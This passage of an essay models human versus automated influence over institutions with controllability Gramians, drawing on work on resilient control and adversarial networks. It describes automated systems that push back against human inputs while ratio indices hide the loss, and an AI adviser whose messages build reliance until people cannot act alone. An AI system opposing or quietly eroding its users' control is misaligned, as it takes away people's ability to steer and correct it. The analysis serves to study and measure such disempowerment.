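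With full access on both sides, the index is 7.32 instead of 1 because the pendulums return to rest on their own, which helps the defender. For a single variable that follows dx/dt = −x + u₁ + u₂, where each side controls one input for a time T, the ratio is e^(2T), or 7.4 when T equals the time constant of 1.

This asymmetry affects any comparison of people with automated systems. If the attacker's inputs are automated, the index measures how easily people can restore an institution's usual state. If people want a lasting change and a program works to restore the old state, the roles are reversed, and the institution's inertia makes the people's change harder. When both sides have equal inputs, either can undo the other's change using about a seventh of the energy that the change took.

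The index also depends heavily on the time allowed. It tends to infinity as that time grows, since every disturbance disappears by itself. It tends to zero as the time shrinks, unless the defender can act directly on every pendulum. Börner and Steinke consider the index most informative for times close to the system's own time scale, where the ranking of defenders stayed the same.

### When some of the controls stop obeying

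In the pendulum test, the defender waits until the attack is over. The problem is harder when both sides act at once. In *Designing Resilient Linear Driftless Systems*, Bouvier and Ornik (2020) study machines that lose control of some of their actuators, the parts that apply inputs. The lost actuators remain as strong as before and may do anything, but sensors show the operators each input as it happens.

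Let B contain the actuators that still obey and C those that don't. In a system without drift, where the state moves only in response to inputs, dx/dt = Bu + Cw. Each side may use at most one unit of energy. Bouvier and Ornik prove that if the matrix

BB′ − CC′

is positive in every direction, the operators can reach any target, given enough time, whatever the lost actuators do. If it is negative in some direction, they can no longer guarantee reaching the target once the horizon is long enough.

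Without drift, the Gramians of the two groups over a time T are T·BB′ and T·CC′, so the condition means that every generalised eigenvalue is greater than 1. If the news site had no drift, its editors would not meet this condition, because their eigenvalue for what readers see is 0.01. The ranking program would not meet it either, because the editors are stronger in coverage. Neither could steer the system in every direction against the other's opposition, which the 48% share of the trace does not show.

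Bouvier and Ornik also show that a system with n state variables needs at least 2n + 1 actuators to tolerate losing control of any one of them. Let S be the sum of the matrices bᵢbᵢ′ over all the actuators, where bᵢ is actuator i's column in the input matrix. The condition for tolerating the loss of actuator i is that S − 2bᵢbᵢ′ be positive definite, which holds exactly when bᵢ′S⁻¹bᵢ is below ½. These values add up to n across all the actuators, so if each is below ½, there must be more than 2n of them.

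The four main control surfaces in a model of the ADMIRE fighter jet control its rates of roll, pitch and yaw. Because the state has three numbers, the jet would need at least seven actuators to survive the loss of any one. With these four, it survives only the loss of its canards, the small wings near the nose. When the canards moved at random in simulation, a controller that measured their movements still brought the jet's rotation to rest, while an ordinary feedback controller that did not use this information failed to do so. A method designed for unseen disturbances could guarantee only a final state within 5.9 units of the target, although the jet began 1.7 units away. By the same reasoning, people can guarantee much more when they can see what automated systems are doing as it happens.

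In a fuller model with 12 actuators, the jet was not resilient to the loss of either of the two that redirect the engine's thrust, because they were far stronger than the rest. Limiting those two to 1.4% of their range made the jet resilient to the loss of any one actuator, but the undamaged jet would then take much longer to reach a target. Limiting the strength of an automated system involves the same trade-off, since people can then overrule it but it can do less for them.

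### Limited inputs and lost time

Real actuators usually have a maximum strength at each moment, so a limit on total energy suits few of them. In *Resilience of Linear Systems to Partial Loss of Control Authority* (2022), Bouvier and Ornik extend the theory to limits on momentary strength and to systems with drift. Their motivating example is the Nauka module, whose thrusters fired because of a software failure after it docked with the International Space Station. The station lost control of its orientation for 45 minutes. Other thrusters eventually fired against Nauka's until the module ran out of fuel.

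One method calculates how much control operators have left after cancelling the worst effects of the actuators they no longer control. For example, if people can push a single number at a rate of up to 3 and an automated system can push against them at up to 2, they have a push of 1 left. If some push is left in every direction, people can always return the system to rest, provided no pattern grows by itself. They can reach every other state only if no pattern fades by itself either, because the pull back toward rest strengthens with distance and eventually exceeds their limited inputs. If the number follows dx/dt = −x plus the two inputs, people can guarantee reaching only values below 1, but could approach 5 with the automated system's help.

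Another approach is to compare times instead of energies. In *Quantitative Resilience of Linear Systems* (2022), Bouvier and Ornik divide the shortest time the intact system needs to reach a target by the shortest time it needs when the lost actuators cause the greatest possible delay, and take the worst case over all starting states. In the example with limits of 3 and 2 but no decay, the two sides move the number at a rate of 5 when they work together, and people move it at a rate of 1 when the other side opposes them. The ratio is 0.2, so opposition makes the task take five times as long.

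This measure requires only a limit on each input, not a conversion factor between squared human and squared automated inputs. It is also easier to explain to a council or a board. But the shortest times usually have no exact formula when a system has drift, so Bouvier and Ornik calculate bounds on the ratio instead.

### What people's own Gramian leaves out

Control energy also depends on what an opponent does to the same network. Kafle, Bartaula and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal Control of Networks in the presence of Attackers and Defenders*, calculate the least energy that defenders need to bring a network back to rest by a deadline while attackers keep pushing it. They assume that the defenders know the form of the attack, which may stay constant, rise steadily or grow exponentially.

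The defenders' Gramian does not depend on the attackers at all. The energy they need is roughly the product of three factors:

- the squared distance from rest at which the attack would leave the network at the deadline
- the inverse of the smallest eigenvalue of the defenders' Gramian
- the squared cosine of the angle between the displacement and the defenders' hardest direction

Suppose the ranking program would move the news site by 0.6 in coverage and 0.8 in what readers see. The squared distance is 1, the inverse of the editors' smallest eigenvalue is 100, and the squared cosine is 0.64, so the editors need about 64 units of control energy to cancel the change (the full calculation gives 64.4). If the program moved only coverage, by 1, the squared cosine would be zero and the approximation would wrongly give zero, since cancelling that change takes 1 unit. For the same W_H, the energy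 the editors need therefore depends on the direction of the change.

Kafle and colleagues found that distance from the defender alone doesn't predict this alignment in small networks. In a star-shaped network with the defender at its centre, an attack two links away took less energy to counter than one next to the defender. In a network of 300 nodes with 30 defenders, attacks next to a defender were usually the easiest to counter. The attacked node's number of links was a poor predictor of how easy the attack was to counter.

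### Automation that reacts to the state

The split W = W_H + W_A treats automated inputs as signals chosen independently of the state. Most automated systems instead respond to what they observe, and their responses become part of the dynamics of the system being steered.

Take one number that follows

dx/dt = −x + u_H + u_A.

With unlimited time, W_H and W_A are both ½. Each side alone needs 2 units of energy to bring x to 1, and each has half of the trace. Now suppose the automated system always pushes back against changes, with u_A = −9x. Substituting gives

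dx/dt = −10x + u_H,

so W_H falls to 1/20 and people need 20 units instead of 2. Holding x at 1 becomes even harder. It took a constant input of 1, and it now takes an input of 10, or 100 times as much energy for each unit of time.

This loss does not show up in the shares. If an analyst fits a model to the site as it runs, A is −10 for both groups. Any further signal through the automated input would fade as fast as a human one, so W_A is also 1/20 and people still have 50% of the trace. The generalised eigenvalue is 1 before and after. A ratio between the groups stays the same when a change weakens both by the same factor, even if one group caused it.

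Automation can also make steering easier. If the automated system carries out human instructions at nine times their strength, u_A = 9u_H and

dx/dt = −x + 10u_H.

W_H rises to 50, and people need only 0.02 units of energy to bring x to 1. The machine has no independent influence as long as it follows instructions, even though it supplies 90% of the push in both directions. Someone who looked only at a record of who applied which input would wrongly conclude that it dominates the system. If the machine stops responding, the energy people need returns to 2 units, and if it starts to push back as before, that energy rises to 20.

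In *A Controllability Gramain Shaping with LMI Constraints under Bures–Wasserstein Distance*, Nishimoto, Onishi and colleagues (2026) consider machines that a person steers while an internal controller applies the input u = Kx. The controller changes the system matrix from A to A + BK, so designers can choose K to shape the Gramian for the person's input, within limits set by how the machine is built.

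Nishimoto and colleagues' main example is a robot that guides visually impaired people along a path. The user should find it easy to hurry the robot forwards but hard to pull it off the path, so the target Gramian has an entry of 1 along the path and 0.001 across it. The basic method reached 0.002 across the path, and an added constraint brought this down to 0.001. With the constraint, the user's forward pull cut the simulated journey from 35.8 seconds to 15.4.

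A small entry in W_H can therefore be a safety feature. The robot's user gives up the ability to stray in exchange for a safe route. But an institution's designers could use the same method to make it hard for members to change the institution in whatever directions the designers chose, and the members' inputs would look the same as before.

### Telling help from displacement

Comparing W_H with the automated system on and off is one way to assess whether automation augments or displaces human control. In the examples above, the energy people need rises from 2 to 20 when the system opposes their inputs and falls to 0.02 when it follows them. Both cases use the same human inputs, so the weights assigned to those inputs cancel as long as automation does not change them. The generalised eigenvalues of the two matrices also don't depend on the units of the state.

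Suppose coverage and what readers see each follow dx/dt = −x + u_H + u_A, where u_H is the editors' input and u_A is the program's. The program matches the editors' input to coverage, so u_A = u_H, but it pulls what readers see back towards its own optimum with u_A = −3x.

| | Program off | Program on |
|---|---|---|
| Energy to change coverage by 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Energy to change what readers see by 1 | 2 | 8 |
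| Trace of W_H | 1 | 2.125 |
| Determinant of W_H | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The program appears to have doubled the editors' capacity when measured by the trace, but to have left it unchanged when measured by the determinant. Measuring each direction separately shows that the program augments the editors' influence over coverage and displaces their influence over readers.

This comparison needs a realistic condition in which the automated input is off. A platform can create one by turning off its ranking program for randomly chosen users. A tax office that has replaced most of its staff with software can't do this, because it might not function without the software.

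The comparison also has to count the right human inputs. Kulveit and colleagues stress that institutions have had to consider people partly because they depend on human labor. Workers can strike, so B_H should include strikes along with votes and purchases. If software takes over nine tenths of the work, a strike by the remaining staff has perhaps a tenth of its former effect, and its contribution to W_H falls to a hundredth because W_H is quadratic in B_H. This loss is a change in B_H that occurs without any automated input opposing a human one, and an analyst who kept the old B_H would miss it.

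### When people act on AI advice

An input is hard to classify as human or automated when an AI system recommends it and a person applies it. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models a person who can always ignore an AI adviser. In each round, the person follows the advice with probability ε and otherwise does what they would have done without it.

The adviser's messages also change ε. If a message builds reliance at rate η, and reliance fades at rate δ, then

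ε(t+1) = (1 − δ)ε(t) + η(1 − ε(t)).

With constant rates, ε approaches η/(η + δ). If η is 3% and δ is 1%, the person eventually follows the advice three quarters of the time. Oberman gives the example of a driver who asks an assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking them, and a year later has the same goals but can't reconstruct the route without help.

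In a linear model, suppose the person's input is u_H = (1 − ε)v + εa, where v is their own plan and a is the advice. The Gramian for the person's own plan is then (1 − ε)²W_H, and the adviser's is ε²W_H. At ε = 0.75, the person needs 16 times as much energy to reach a target through their own plans as they would at ε = 0. An analyst whose records show only who entered each input would still attribute all of W_H to the person.

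The human and automated parts do not add up to W_H. At ε = 0.5 each is a quarter of W_H, because the person and the adviser share one input and have its full effect only when their choices agree. An analyst can still compare the two parts, but dividing W_H into human and automated percentages would be arbitrary.

Relying on an adviser isn't necessarily harmful. Oberman defines a person's power as the results they can guarantee whatever the adviser says, and divides the loss into the change the adviser has already made to the person's situation and the reduction in what the person can still guarantee from there. Oberman then subtracts a credit for help the adviser actually gives. Someone with an excellent adviser may therefore be better off overall even if they can guarantee very little alone.

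The model leaves out people who use advice to make a better plan of their own. A driver told to turn left might infer that there is traffic ahead and choose a different route. In the blended input, this would improve v instead of raising ε. Randomly varying the advice would show how much it affects behaviour, but not whether people obeyed it or reasoned from it. That distinction is much of the difference between displacement and augmentation.

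### Capacity, use and purpose

A Gramian describes what a group could achieve with one unit of energy if it used its inputs as well as possible, but actual behaviour can fall far short of that. Börner and Steinke tested their index on a defender that ran an ordinary feedback controller on the left pendulum, without planning a special response to each attack. The attacker knew this and planned accordingly.

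| Attacker's access | Index | Measured energy ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 466 | 3.53 |
| Middle | 115 | 1.08 |
| Right | 465 | 3.95 |
| All | 77 | 0.73 |

The index was more than 100 times the measured ratio in every case. But it correctly showed that the defender was weakest against an attack on all three pendulums and next weakest against an attack on the middle one. So even when the index ranks attacks correctly, its size may be a poor guide to what happens in practice.

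The gap between the minimum control energy and the energy actually used may be wider for people than for programs. A ranking program can calculate something close to the best input at every step. A million voters would have to agree on a plan, time their actions and keep to the plan, and the energy formula does not include the effort of coordinating them. If people act less efficiently than automated systems, the Gramian overstates people's influence relative to those systems.

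W_A also does not depend on whether the program serves its readers, its owner or nobody in particular. People can change the programs behind most automated inputs, so W_A may partly measure the capacity of a company's managers. To find out whether humans are losing influence to machines, rather than readers to managers, an analyst should group the inputs by who can change them. For example, a heating program belongs with the tenant's inputs if the tenant can rewrite it, and with the landlord's if only the landlord can.

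### The case for and against an index

The best reason to use generalised eigenvalues as an indicator is that they can show a loss of influence that totals hide. For example, the editors of the news site account for 48% of the trace but have almost no say in what readers see. Labour's share of GDP or the number of decisions people make could hide a similar loss if people kept many minor powers but lost an important one.

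The index is also more reliable when an analyst follows one institution over time. Nobody knows how many units of computing should count as one hour of canvassing, but if that exchange rate stays fixed, it cancels when the analyst divides this year's values by last year's. If the editors' values fall from 10 and 0.01 to 5 and 0.01, their relative capacity in coverage has halved at any exchange rate. This would work less well if automation quickly became cheaper, since the exchange rate would then change.

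The most serious objection comes from the example of the system that pushes back. Its feedback multiplied the energy people need by ten but left every ratio between the groups unchanged. An index is a poor warning of disempowerment if it shows perfect equality while people lose nine tenths of their capacity. The remedy is to report, alongside any ratio, the energy people need to make the changes they care about, with the automated system on and off. That would require data on how a real institution responds to human inputs in both conditions, and the companies that run the automated systems will probably have such data first.

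Like the brain scores, such an indicator would have to outperform simpler measures, such as the proxies that Kulveit and colleagues list. One could test this on decisions where people and an automated system pushed toward different outcomes, by checking whether control energy predicts which side prevailed more accurately than a count of each side's decisions does.
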